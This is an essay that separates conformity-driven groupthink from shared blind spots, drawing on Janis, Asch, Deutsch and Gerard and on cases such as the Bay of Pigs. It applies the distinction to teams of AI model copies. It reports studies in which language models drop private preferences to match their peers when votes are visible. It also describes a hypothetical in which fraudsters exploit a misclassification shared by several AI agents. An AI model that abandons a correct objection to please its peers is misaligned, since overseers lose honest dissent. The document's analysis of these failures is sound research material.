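# Groupthink and Shared Blind Spots: Two Ways Homogeneous Groups Fail, and Which One Applies to Organizations of AI Copies

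## Two ways a group of similar members can agree on a mistake

In 1971, the psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink to describe a failure of close-knit groups in which members strive so hard for unanimity that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. As Aldag (2022) recounts in *Groupthink*, Janis held that cohesion (members' attachment to their group), stress and temporary low self-esteem together produce concurrence-seeking, a tendency to seek agreement at the expense of critical judgment. Aldag finds little experimental support for the model as a whole, but people now apply the term to almost any bad decision a group makes without dissent.

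The loose use of "groupthink" covers two different failures. Members may suppress their doubts, which is the failure Janis described, or they may have no doubts because they all know the same things and have all overlooked the same thing. The difference matters for committees of people, but it matters more for teams of copies of a single AI model, which have had exactly the same training and have no evident need for anyone's approval.

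Suppose nine reviewers meet to judge a hospital's plan to move its patient records to new software over a weekend. The plan is flawed because it gives the staff no way to return to the old system if the new software fails on Monday. The reviewers discuss the plan and approve it unanimously. The day before, an assistant had asked each of them separately whether the plan was sound and recorded the answers. The group could have reached its decision in two ways, and the minutes might read much the same in both. In the first, six reviewers had told the assistant they objected, but all six dropped their objections by the time of the vote. In the second, nobody had objected, and the meeting changed nobody's answer.

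The panel with six doubters went wrong by the *conformity route*, because its members changed their stated answers towards one another's. Conformity here means any such change, whatever the motive. The panel without doubters went wrong by the *shared-error route*, because its members would have made the same mistake separately. Only the assistant's record distinguishes the two routes. This record is the *separate-answer baseline*, the answers members give before they see anyone else's.

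Six doubters can give way to three supporters because each doubter knows only his or her own doubt. Aldag points to Richard Schanck's work in the 1930s on "pluralistic ignorance", in which each person who disagrees with the preferred solution believes that nobody else does, and so says nothing.

The panel without doubters needs another explanation. Nine people who erred independently would seldom all miss the same flaw, unless nearly everybody misses it. Errors are *correlated* when they coincide more often than independent errors would. Among people, this usually has an ordinary cause, and the nine may have had the same schooling or learned from past projects that happened not to need a way back.

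### Conforming to be accepted and conforming to be right

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons people move towards one another's answers. Normative influence is the pull to meet other people's expectations in order to win approval and avoid rejection, as when a reviewer keeps quiet so as not to look difficult. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", as when a reviewer reasons that he has probably misread the plan because eight competent colleagues see no problem.

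Informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, a real change of opinion, according to the BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*. A person under normative influence may instead say things they do not believe. An anonymous ballot after the meeting would therefore reveal the doubts of the reviewer who kept quiet, but not the earlier doubts of the reviewer whom colleagues had persuaded, so the baseline has to be recorded before the discussion.

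Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences in an experiment. Students had to say which of three lines matched a given line, an easy task, and on 24 occasions three other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the others gave that wrong answer about 7.1 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw what they took to be the others' answers as lights on a panel still did so about 5.9 times. In the earlier studies by Solomon Asch that the design was based on, people who judged alone made well under one error each. So most of the conformity remained even when the others could not show disapproval face to face. The result probably overstates how much of the conformity was purely informational, since many of the students behind partitions did not realize that their answers were anonymous.

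Another condition shows the normative side. The experimenters told some of the students behind partitions that they formed a team, and promised theatre tickets to the teams with the fewest errors. The prize raised errors to about 12.5, even though it rewarded accuracy, and seven of the fifteen students spontaneously mentioned feeling obligated to the others.

Only normative influence depends on esteem needs, meaning a person's need for others' approval and for a good opinion of themselves. Deutsch and Gerard give the example of someone who judges by eye which of two lines is longer, then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different answer. The person may well change their mind, but presumably not to win the instrument's approval. Similarly, a group member without esteem needs can still conform, giving up a correct answer because the others' agreement looks like good evidence.

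The need for esteem can also lead a member to resist the group. In Deutsch and Gerard's account, people also hold expectations of themselves, and they gain self-approval by sticking to their own judgment. In the face-to-face setting, students who wrote down their answers before seeing the others' went on to make about 1.7 errors instead of 7.1. If part of that resistance comes from pride in one's own judgment, a member without esteem needs would feel no pressure to please but would also lack one reason to stick to what they saw for themselves.

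### What a copy of an AI model is

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, computing which pieces are likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 experts, developers first feed the network an immense number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Developers then refine the model with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. The weights store what the model has learned. An AI agent is such a model plus software that lets it use tools, keep notes and pursue a goal over many steps.

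A copy is one running instance of a model. Whether to count nine copies running on the same weights as nine agents or one depends partly on the purpose of the count. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, treat each running instance as a distinct agent with its own context. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on the individuality of AI systems, presents both that view and another, in which all the conversations that run on the same weights belong to a single individual. Both views matter for group error because copies share weights but each has its own context.

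Copies of an AI model share the same weights, and therefore the same knowledge, habits and gaps. If training left the model with a poor grasp of how software migrations fail, every copy has that weakness, and a tenth copy brings nothing that the other nine lacked. According to Reid and colleagues, one flaw can recur identically across a whole population of instances, which has no analogue in a workforce of independently minded employees.

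Copies can differ in whatever reaches them after training. One may have instructions to look for security problems while another has instructions to check the budget. One may have notes in its memory from last week's failed rehearsal, or an appendix to the plan that the others never got. All this enters the model's context window, the text it can refer back to as it writes. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares this window to a working memory, separate from the training data. Two copies with identical inputs can also give different answers, because the software usually picks each next piece of text at random from the likely ones, weighted by probability.

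Copies do not always agree, but a vote among them mainly cancels errors that come from random sampling. It does not correct a gap in their shared training. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the errors of language models that worked alone on a set of forecasting questions. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The second figure shows how much overlap remains even without common weights, since some questions are hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested how well language models judge what a teammate has in mind, found that copies failed together far more often than independent judges would, and traced most of the excess to shared difficulty. So even when a baseline of separate answers shows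 that nine copies would all have made a mistake alone, the cause may be the difficulty of the question rather than the fact that they are copies.

Teams of AI copies are already in use. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem and shared their findings through a common forum. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week, so agents with the same training can still get good results. But they could also agree on a mistake in either way, because they share the same blind spots and can read one another's conclusions on the forum.

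Early evidence suggests that such agents are open to normative influence as well as informational influence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told each of six models that it was taking part in a meeting of 20 that would vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave the model a private preference and told it that some of its peers preferred the other fruit. The choice has no correct answer, so the peers' opinions gave the model little evidence about which fruit to choose. Four of the six models switched more often when the instructions said that the ballot would name each voter than when it was anonymous, and five switched more often when the vote would also count in a later evaluation. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) examined cases in which a model's own evidence and the group's evidence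 exactly balanced. In a legal scenario with high uncertainty, the models leaned towards the group, which the study reports as preliminary evidence of something like normative influence.

Neither result shows that a model wants to be liked. A model trained on human writing may well reproduce how people vote when others are watching, without any need for approval. The group loses the objection in either case. Copies have no evident need for esteem, which is a reason to expect less normative conformity from them than from people, but how much less has to be measured.

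Conformity is at least easier to measure in AI copies than in human reviewers, who can't be reset after a meeting. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on AI identity, observes that operators can run an AI system many times in parallel and roll it back to an earlier state. To check whether a copy merely followed its peers, an operator can restart it from the moment before it read their answers and ask again.

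### Why the remedy depends on the route

In the panel with six doubters, members already had the knowledge that would have saved the hospital. A chair can give them a chance to share it by inviting objections, keeping her own opinion back until the end, or collecting votes before the discussion. These steps would not help the panel without doubters, because all nine reviewers are sincerely satisfied and have no objections to share.

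The contrast is a little less sharp if the chair also orders one member to attack the plan. That member will reread it looking for flaws and may notice one that the first reading missed. This helps if the members overlooked something they knew enough to catch. If all nine lack the relevant knowledge, so does the critic, who will probably object to something else. The knowledge then has to come from outside the group, for example from a person who has lived through a failed migration or from a rehearsal in which the new software breaks down.

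*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank whose fraud detection relies on five specialized AI agents, all variants of one underlying model. Fraudsters find a kind of wording that this model consistently misclassifies, and all five agents let the transactions through. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence, and the fraud continues until human auditors spot the pattern. More candour among the agents would not have helped, but a different model or an outside check might have. The team's 2026 report lists separate remedies for the two causes, which it calls the structural and dynamic pathways to false consensus.

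The opposite misdiagnosis can also do harm. Suppose one of nine copies received the appendix that reveals the flaw, raised the problem in its first draft, and withdrew it after reading eight approvals. Someone who assumes that copies fail only through shared gaps might replace half the team with another company's model. But a member who raised the objection could still withdraw it after reading the other answers. A simpler remedy would have been to collect every answer before showing any of them.

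The two routes can also combine. In another version of the hospital example, seven of the nine approve the plan when the assistant asks them separately, and two object. The seven approvals are a case of shared error. In the meeting, the two objectors see that their seven colleagues agree and give way, perhaps to avoid a quarrel, or perhaps because they take the majority as strong evidence. The vote is again nine to none. Something similar can happen when copies debate. In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu in which discussions among similar models converged on the majority view, and they add that a misconception from common training data can produce that majority.

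For a doubter among copies, the majority's agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Seven engineers from different firms who each find the plan sound provide seven separate judgments, while seven copies with the same gap provide something closer to one. A copy that allowed for this would hold out longer against its peers than a person should against seven independent experts. The baseline still separates the two failures in the mixed case, since it shows that seven of the nine wrong votes were wrong from the start and two were not. Protecting the two objectors would keep their argument under discussion, but they would still lose a plain majority vote, seven to two, unless the rules treated a reasoned objection as grounds for checking the plan.

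## Janis's theory and the historical cases behind it

Janis started from a decision that seemed too foolish for the people who had made it. In April 1961, a brigade of Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated it within days. President John F. Kennedy had approved the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plan for the invasion after discussing it with some of the most capable men in American government. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, Janis, a psychologist at Yale, suggested in a seminar that these men might have behaved like the ordinary groups he studied, whose members often sought agreement when they felt strong solidarity.

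In an early draft of his article *Groupthink*, Janis (1971) dismissed stupidity as an explanation. He also thought it was not enough to examine each adviser separately for a passing mood or for "chronic blind spots" that came from that adviser's own prejudices. Such personal blind spots differ from one adviser to the next, so colleagues can make up for them. Janis then turned to group dynamics without considering a blind spot that all the advisers shared.

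### From cohesion to a bad decision

Janis published his theory in a 1972 book and revised it in 1982. In the revised model, certain conditions lead members to seek concurrence, which produces eight symptoms. These lead the group to make its decision in a defective way, which lowers its chance of success.

Cohesion is the only necessary condition for groupthink, though Janis did not think every cohesive group succumbs. He himself raised the objection that people who feel accepted by a group ought to censor themselves less, because they have less reason to fear punishment for speaking out. He answered that groupthink does not depend on fear. Members adopt the group's norms as their own, and an inner reluctance to cause disunity inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Janis calls this "non-deliberate suppression of critical thought". In the hospital example,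 a reviewer affected in this way would object to the plan if someone asked him about it at home, but in the meeting the objection would not occur to him.

The other conditions make groupthink more likely in a cohesive group. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) describes each variable in the 1982 version. Four are structural faults: the group is insulated from outside opinion, has no tradition of impartial leadership, lacks norms that require a methodical procedure, and has members who are alike. The rest concern the situation. Members face a serious external threat and see little hope of a better solution than the leader's. Their self-esteem may also be temporarily low because they have recently failed, the task seems too hard, or every option looks morally wrong.

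Janis sorted the eight symptoms into three types. Two are overestimations of the group (the illusion of invulnerability and the belief in its own morality), two are forms of closed-mindedness (rationalization and stereotypes), and the other four are pressures towards uniformity. The examples below come from Janis's article. The last column is an assessment of whether the symptom would also appear in a group whose members had shared the mistake from the start.

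| Symptom | Janis's example | Likely under shared error alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Told that the Navy had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, Admiral Kimmel joked at Pearl Harbor that they might be rounding Diamond Head | Yes, if each officer already underrated the danger |
| Belief in the group's morality | President Johnson's advisers rated bombing targets in Vietnam on four factors, including civilian casualties, and averaged the ratings | Yes |
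| Collective rationalization | Some advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to talks, and if not, another four weeks would | Yes, since people also explain away bad news alone |
| Stereotypes of opponents | Kennedy's advisers thought Castro too weak and too dull to resist | Yes |
| Pressure on dissenters | Johnson greeted his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" | No |
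| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, kept his objections out of the meetings | No |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and two of his chief advisers held widely differing assumptions about the invasion | No, because the agreement would be real |
| Mindguards, who shield the group from unwelcome information | Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, told Schlesinger to stop pressing his case | Only against outsiders |

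Only the pressures towards uniformity help to tell the two routes apart. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, narrow the signs of groupthink further. They regard confidence in a decision, and even pressure to reach consensus, as common to many groups and sometimes useful, and consider mindguards and self-censorship better signs.

The symptoms lead to seven defects of decision-making. The group considers too few alternatives and too few of its objectives. It neglects the risks of the choice it prefers and does not reconsider the options it rejected. Its members search poorly for information, favour the facts that suit them, and make no contingency plans.

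### What self-esteem explains

Janis thought that people seek concurrence partly to cope with doubts about their decisions, not only because agreement is pleasant. In his account, officials who share responsibility for vital decisions keep hearing about setbacks, and each one makes them doubt the wisdom and morality of what they have already done. They cope by supporting one another. Janis describes the symptoms of groupthink as "a mutual effort among the group members to maintain self-esteem ...".

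According to Janis, many of the symptoms comfort members in a particular way. The illusion of invulnerability reduces their anxiety about taking risks, and rationalizations make those risks look smaller. Belief in the group's morality prevents shame and guilt, while a contemptuous view of the enemy gives them pride in a lofty mission. Open disagreement would remove these comforts, because each member would again have to face the possibility of a serious error. So members keep disagreements from surfacing, often without quite realizing it.

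According to teaching material from McGraw Hill, critics complained in 1980 that Janis discussed self-esteem but left it out of his theory, which they called "a grab-bag of phenomena". The 1982 revision of the theory included temporarily low self-esteem among the causes of groupthink.

A group whose members felt no shame, anxiety or wounded pride would not need this mutual comfort, so it would lack the central motive in Janis's explanation. This is the best reason to doubt that the theory applies to copies of an AI model. But his article also describes informational influence, which does not require these emotions. Janis writes that when people who respect one another's opinions reach a unanimous view, each is likely to feel that it must be true. The structural faults do not obviously depend on such emotions either. An operator can cut a team of copies off from outside opinion, or have a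 lead agent announce its preference at the start.

### Members who are alike

Janis later added homogeneity, the similarity of members' social backgrounds and ideology, to his list of structural faults. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, traces the addition to his study of Watergate, the scandal in which President Nixon and his aides covered up their side's part in a burglary of Democratic Party offices. Janis's 1971 article had already mentioned groups whose members share the same values.

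In Janis's model, homogeneity does harm only by promoting concurrence-seeking. It might do so because people with the same schooling and politics like each other's views, and an objector stands out more among them. But homogeneity could also cause error by itself. Suppose ten advisers have read the same reports and hold the same low opinion of a foreign army. Each would underestimate that army even if he worked alone. When they meet, they consider only two options because everyone thinks of the same two. They consult no outside expert because no question seems open, and they plan for no setback because none of them expects one. These defects are all on Janis's list, but here they arise without any member seeking agreement.

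The model therefore needs a second path, directly from homogeneity to defective decisions, which Janis did not draw. The psychologist Clark McCauley's (1989) re-analysis of Janis's cases offers some indirect support for it. McCauley asked whether members had privately accepted the group's decision or had only gone along with it in public. As Esser reports, he concluded that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promotes his own view, and homogeneity, and that a lack of homogeneity may predict mere compliance. If so, people in uniform groups are more likely than people in mixed groups to believe in the decisions they support. That would fit a belief that members already held before the meeting, although they could also have persuaded one another during it. McCauley examined only eight decisions, so the pattern is tentative.

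### The Bay of Pigs

The invasion plan depended on six assumptions, all of them mistaken. Domsalla lists them with page references in *Groupthink Precis*, a set of study notes on Janis's 1982 book. The advisers expected the world to believe the cover story and not blame the United States. They thought Cuba's air force was ineffectual and its army weak. They believed the exiles had high morale and did not need American support. They expected the landing to set off uprisings across Cuba, and they thought the exiles could escape to the mountains if all this failed.

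Schlesinger is the clearest case of a member who had doubts and withheld them. Before the invasion he put strong objections in a memorandum to Kennedy and to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state. In the meetings, he later wrote in a memoir, he raised only "a few timid questions". He reproached himself bitterly for his silence and explained that the circumstances of the discussion had undone his impulse to protest. At a birthday party Robert Kennedy took him aside, asked why he was opposed, and told him that the president had made up his mind and that everyone should now help. At the most important meeting the president asked each member for his vote but did not call on Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about.

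Strong objections also came from three officials outside the group who had learned of the plan: Chester Bowles, the under-secretary of state; Edward R. Murrow, who ran the government's information agency; and Roger Hilsman, Rusk's head of intelligence. Rusk did not pass their objections on. Kennedy did invite Senator J. William Fulbright to put his misgivings to the meeting, but when Fulbright finished speaking, Kennedy moved to another item without asking for reactions.

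Bowles, Murrow and Hilsman spoke up, but Rusk kept their warnings from the others, so most of the advisers didn't know about them during the discussion. A mindguard can thus keep a whole group from learning of a warning, and members who never hear it have no doubts to suppress.

Kennedy seems to have asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but Janis still blames the way he ran the meetings. Whenever somebody expressed a tentative doubt, Kennedy let the CIA's representatives refute it at once and did not ask whether others shared it.

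The assumptions about Castro's forces are harder to explain by silence. Janis writes that none of Kennedy's advisers questioned the CIA planners about three of them: that old bombers could destroy the Cuban air force before the landing, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against the Cuban army, and that Castro was not clever enough to put down uprisings. He concedes that faulty intelligence deserves much of the blame, but counts the lack of questions as a symptom of groupthink. It could equally be a sign of shared error. If the advisers all took their picture of Cuba from the same briefings, each would have made the same mistake alone. Secrecy would have added to the problem, since according to one official explanation in Domsalla's notes, the planners kept the plan from the government's own experts.

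The doubts that members withheld also may not have concerned the assumptions that proved fatal. Janis describes Schlesinger and Fulbright as doubting the morality of the invasion. A full debate on whether it was right might have stopped it without leading anyone to ask how many troops Castro could bring to the beach. The Bay of Pigs therefore looks like a mixture of groupthink and shared blind spots. Schlesinger recorded his view separately in a memorandum before the discussion, which shows that at least one man disagreed and then fell silent. Janis's account has no comparable record of what the others thought of the Cuban army before they first met.

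### The good decisions and the remedies

The fiascos Janis first studied were the Bay of Pigs, the lack of preparation for Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the decision to carry the Korean War into North Korea in 1950, and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two decisions he thought were good, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He later added Watergate to test whether the theory held beyond the original cases.

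The missile crisis matters most for the argument because essentially the same group had approved the invasion of Cuba, and Kennedy had since changed how it worked. If the same people show groupthink on one occasion and not on another, Janis reasoned, "the determining factors must lie in the circumstances of their deliberations". This is a sound argument against blaming the members' fixed characters, but a weaker one against shared error, since people can share a gap in one subject and not in another. The members were also not quite the same in 1962, because they had a disaster to learn from. McCauley also divided the missile crisis into two decisions. In his reading, the group quickly settled on a military response, which he counted as groupthink, and only then carefully weighed what form the response should take.

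Janis drew nine recommendations from the two good decisions. Several would help members voice doubts they already have. The leader should ask every member to act as a critic, accept criticism of his judgment, and keep his preferences to himself at the start. At least one member should play devil's advocate at each meeting that evaluates alternatives. The group should sometimes split into subgroups under different chairs, and after a preliminary decision it should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air any remaining doubts.

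His other recommendations could also help a group whose members have no doubts. He recommended that members discuss the question with trusted colleagues in their own departments and report the reactions. He also recommended inviting outside experts to challenge the group, having several groups work on the same question under different leaders, and spending a whole session if necessary on a rival's warning signals and possible intentions. Janis admitted that these steps have drawbacks, including slow debates in a crisis, hurt feelings and a greater risk of leaks. An organization of AI copies could take most of these steps, but a parallel group adds little if it consists of more copies reading the same reports.

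### Re-examining the cases

The most ambitious re-examination is *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992), which coded Janis's seven decisions and three more that he had suggested as candidates. According to Esser, the researchers took books and articles on each case and sorted a fixed set of statements about group behaviour by how well each fitted the author's account. They then compared the result with the pattern for an ideal case of groupthink and with patterns for other kinds of poor and careful decision-making.

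The comparison confirmed Janis's classification of all seven cases. It also classified the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, but not President Ford's military rescue of the ship *Mayaguez* or President Carter's failed attempt to free the American hostages in Iran. An earlier, more casual study had found all eight symptoms in the Iran decision, which shows how easily someone looking for symptoms in a failure can find them. If Tetlock and colleagues are right, the Iran mission failed even though the group had deliberated with some care.

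Tetlock and colleagues also tested the chain of causes with a statistical model. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking, concurrence-seeking to the symptoms, and the symptoms to defective decisions. The links from cohesion and from a stressful situation were weak, and they proposed a simpler model without either. Janis counted low self-esteem as part of the situation, so the remaining conditions do not obviously require members to have feelings about themselves or one another. Still, the data came from ten cases, as told by authors who knew how each had ended.

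Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He still saw the decisions as errors, but thought the members' efforts to preserve the group's cohesion mattered less than Janis had claimed. In his reading, Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and wanted above all to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. Rose lists the study among those that found something other than groupthink.

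Kramer's account competes with both groupthink and shared blind spots as an explanation. If a president chose for political reasons, his advisers' silence or ignorance may have made little difference. Robert Kennedy's remark that the president had made up his mind fits Kramer's account at least as well as Janis's. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) stays closer to Janis and attributes both failures to a "runaway norm" within the advisory groups.

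Aldag and Fuller criticize the model's logic. A researcher who looks only at fiascos cannot discover what causes them, because successful groups may have the same features. People who know that a decision ended badly also tend to infer that the process was bad. Some of the findings that support the theory are nearly true by definition. When a leader pushes his own view and shuts off discussion, the group will naturally survey its alternatives incompletely, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence for the theory. Aldag and Fuller add that members may conform as a deliberate political choice, to please a powerful leader or protect a career, rather than from a drive towards agreement.

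Janis included two successes, the Marshall Plan and the blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis, but they hardly differ from the failures in the conditions he named. McCauley looked for eight conditions, a list slightly different from Janis's, in each of the eight decisions he studied. Cohesion and external threat were present in all eight, so they could not distinguish good decisions from bad. The Bay of Pigs had five of the eight conditions, as did the carefully weighed decision to blockade Cuba. Pearl Harbor had only three, one fewer than the Marshall Plan. The six conditions that varied appeared 21 times out of a possible 36 in the groupthink decisions. Watergate had all six, and without it the count was 15 out of 30.

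Even the group's cohesion is open to dispute, because it depends on whom one counts as a member. A 1974 study by the psychologist Bertram Raven found that Nixon's circle of twelve had little team spirit and was held together by loyalty to Nixon and the wish to belong. Janis replied that the real decision-makers were five men who got on well when they made the crucial decisions.

### The defence, and what the case records lack

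Defenders of the theory have replies to much of this. Esser thinks the case research extended the theory to new settings, and points out that Tetlock and colleagues used a more systematic method to code the cases and divided them the same way Janis had. A 1987 study by Janis, Gregory Herek and Paul Huth did not limit itself to fiascos. It scored 19 international crises separately for defects in the decision process and for the outcome. Crises with more defects ended worse for American interests and raised international conflict more. Esser takes this as support for one part of the theory, that poor procedure leads to poor results.

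Janis required practically all the symptoms of groupthink, along with the prior conditions and the resulting defects, so he can't fairly be blamed when others diagnose it in a disaster from two or three symptoms. Supporters can also argue that the laboratory experiments critics cite seldom reproduced the stress and loyalty of a real crisis. Aldag, one of the theory's most persistent critics, grants in his 2022 article that the remedies may be useful in highly stressful decisions.

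These replies answer the charge that the theory is empty better than they rule out shared error as an explanation. The 1987 study links bad procedure to bad outcomes, but a group may search poorly for information either because its members are protecting one another's confidence or because none of them sees anything to search for. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded the official investigation of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and found twice as many statements for groupthink as against it. They acknowledged that the defects in decision-making might fit any theory of poor decisions, and Aldag and Fuller note that none of the statements concerned the group's cohesion.

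The historical record usually lacks each member's judgment before the group met. Janis observed that the evidence for one of his symptoms, the belief in the group's morality, is mostly negative, consisting of what members left unsaid. But members may have been silent because they suppressed their doubts or because they had none. Later testimony does not settle which, since participants in a famous failure have a motive to remember doubts, and those who had absorbed the group's view may sincerely remember none. Selecting cases by their bad outcome makes this worse, because an investigator who expects to find suppressed dissent can usually find somebody who worried.

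Pearl Harbor shows how much the cases Janis called groupthink can differ. Janis reports that Kimmel's officers convinced themselves that Japan would never risk a full-scale surprise attack, because it would start a war Japan was bound to lose. His article names no officer there who disagreed but kept quiet, as Schlesinger did in Washington. The officers may have talked one another into this belief, or each may have already held it on arriving in Hawaii.

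## Experiments with human groups

Nobody can now find out what Admiral Kimmel's officers believed before they reached Hawaii, but experimenters can ask people for a judgment before a meeting, or give the same problem to similar people who work alone. Most have used these methods to study conformity, while others have studied groups whose members are already wrong when the discussion starts.

### One student against a unanimous majority

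*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) used a task that almost nobody gets wrong alone. About eight male students sat in a classroom and said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a given line. All but one of them were working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The remaining student sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he spoke.

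As a control, Asch had 37 similar students judge the lines individually and write down their answers. They were wrong 0.7% of the time, and 35 of them made no errors. The 123 students who faced a majority were wrong 36.8% of the time. Nearly all of these errors came from conformity, since the students would almost certainly have answered correctly alone. About a quarter of the students never went along with the majority, and about another quarter went along with it in eight or more of the twelve rounds.

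*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes interviews with the students after the experiment. Those who gave in most offered several reasons. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect they had to hide, which is close to the concern for self-esteem in Janis's theory. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, but still went along. All those who gave in underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to be careful with what committee members say years later about their own silence.

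Asch also varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had little effect, with students answering wrongly 3.6% of the time, but the error rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three. With larger majorities, even of fifteen, it stayed between about 31% and 37%. If the students had treated each person's answer as separate evidence, fifteen people should have persuaded them far more than three. Perhaps they assumed that the later speakers were copying the earlier ones, or perhaps contradicting three people is about as embarrassing as contradicting fifteen.

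When one ally gave correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors as when they faced the majority alone. Errors still fell to 9% when the dissenter always chose a line that was further off than the majority's. Breaking the unanimity was apparently enough to free many students to report what they saw. If the ally went over to the majority halfway through, errors rose to about the level of students who had been alone all along. They rose less if he left the room for an appointment.

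In another variation, 14 students wrote their answers down while the majority continued to speak aloud. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate, and none of them made the majority's most extreme errors. Some conformity therefore remained when students did not answer publicly. But their answers were not fully private, because all but one of the 14 assumed that Asch would compare what they had written with what the others said.

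### Anonymity, prior answers and difficulty

Deutsch and Gerard went further in removing the audience by using partitions and buttons, and conformity again fell but did not disappear. They also varied how students recorded their own judgment before seeing the others' answers. Some students behind partitions wrote it on a toy pad and wiped it off after each round, so nobody else could read it. They made 3.9 errors, compared with 5.9 for students who recorded nothing. Students who wrote on an unsigned sheet of paper, which they later threw away, made 1.4, the same as students who signed their sheets and handed them in.

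Deutsch and Gerard suspect that the students treated anything written on paper as visible to others. If so, people hold to their judgments somewhat more firmly after recording them privately, and much more firmly when others might see the record. A committee that collects written answers before it meets therefore makes its members' opinions harder to shift as well as measuring them.

The students also made more errors when they had reason to be less sure of themselves. In half of the rounds, the experimenters removed the lines before anyone answered, so the students had to rely on memory. Errors rose from 2.2 to 2.6 out of 12. Students who started with the memory rounds also made more errors in total (5.7) than those who started with the lines in view (4.1), perhaps because having given in once made it easier to give in again. Committees usually face questions harder than the length of a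 line, so they may be more open to influence than Asch's students. But Deutsch and Gerard add that someone who believes the others find the question just as hard has less reason to trust their answers.

Asch's students also lost nothing by being wrong. *The power of social influence*, a replication published in 2023, therefore paid some participants for correct answers. Errors against a unanimous majority fell from about 33% to about 25%, so most of the conformity remained. Earlier studies it reviews had conflicting results. In one, Robert Baron and colleagues had 90 people identify figures they had seen, alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. Making accuracy more important reduced conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This fits informational influence, because people who badly want the right answer and cannot work it out have good reason to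 consider what others say.

How strongly people conform also depends on when and where they live. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's task or a close variant, and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Asch's figure of 36.8% therefore describes young American men of one period, and we cannot assume it applies to other groups, let alone to AI agents.

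### Laboratory tests of groupthink

Asch's groups had no leader and nothing to decide, so they do not test Janis's theory, but they do offer a hint about cohesion. At one of the three colleges where Asch worked, the lone student often knew the members of the majority, and some were his friends. The error rate there was 33.4%, compared with 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two. This evidence is weak, because the differences were not statistically significant and the college prided itself on teaching independence, but it does not suggest that friendship makes people give in.

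Matie Flowers ran the earliest direct test of groupthink, published in 1977. According to Esser and to Aldag and Fuller, teams of undergraduates played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Some teams consisted of friends and others of strangers. Flowers had trained some leaders to encourage open discussion and others to press for their own decision and for unanimity. She gave each member facts that the others did not have and counted how many the team mentioned. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and mentioned more facts, while friendship made no difference to either.

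In a test published in 1985, Carrie Leana had teams of students decide the order in which a hypothetical firm should lay off six employees. Teams with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions, and they tended to adopt the leader's solution if he stated it early. Yet their members privately agreed with that solution less than members of other teams agreed with theirs. This is a clear sign of normative influence, because the members gave way without changing their minds. Contrary to Janis's prediction about cohesion, members who had worked together before held back less information than members who had not. People may find it easier to speak up among colleagues they know, an objection Janis had raised against his own theory.

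Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) thought the members of groups in earlier experiments had not seen themselves as a group. They had some teams discuss what they had in common and wear group labels. To create a threat, they told some teams they would film the discussion and show it in training classes if the team did badly. The teams had to decide how to handle an ageing worker who was slowing down his workmates, and two raters judged the solutions. Cohesive teams under threat decided badly, as the theory predicts, but so did teams that were neither cohesive nor under threat. Members of cohesive teams also reported less self-censorship, which the theory does not predict.

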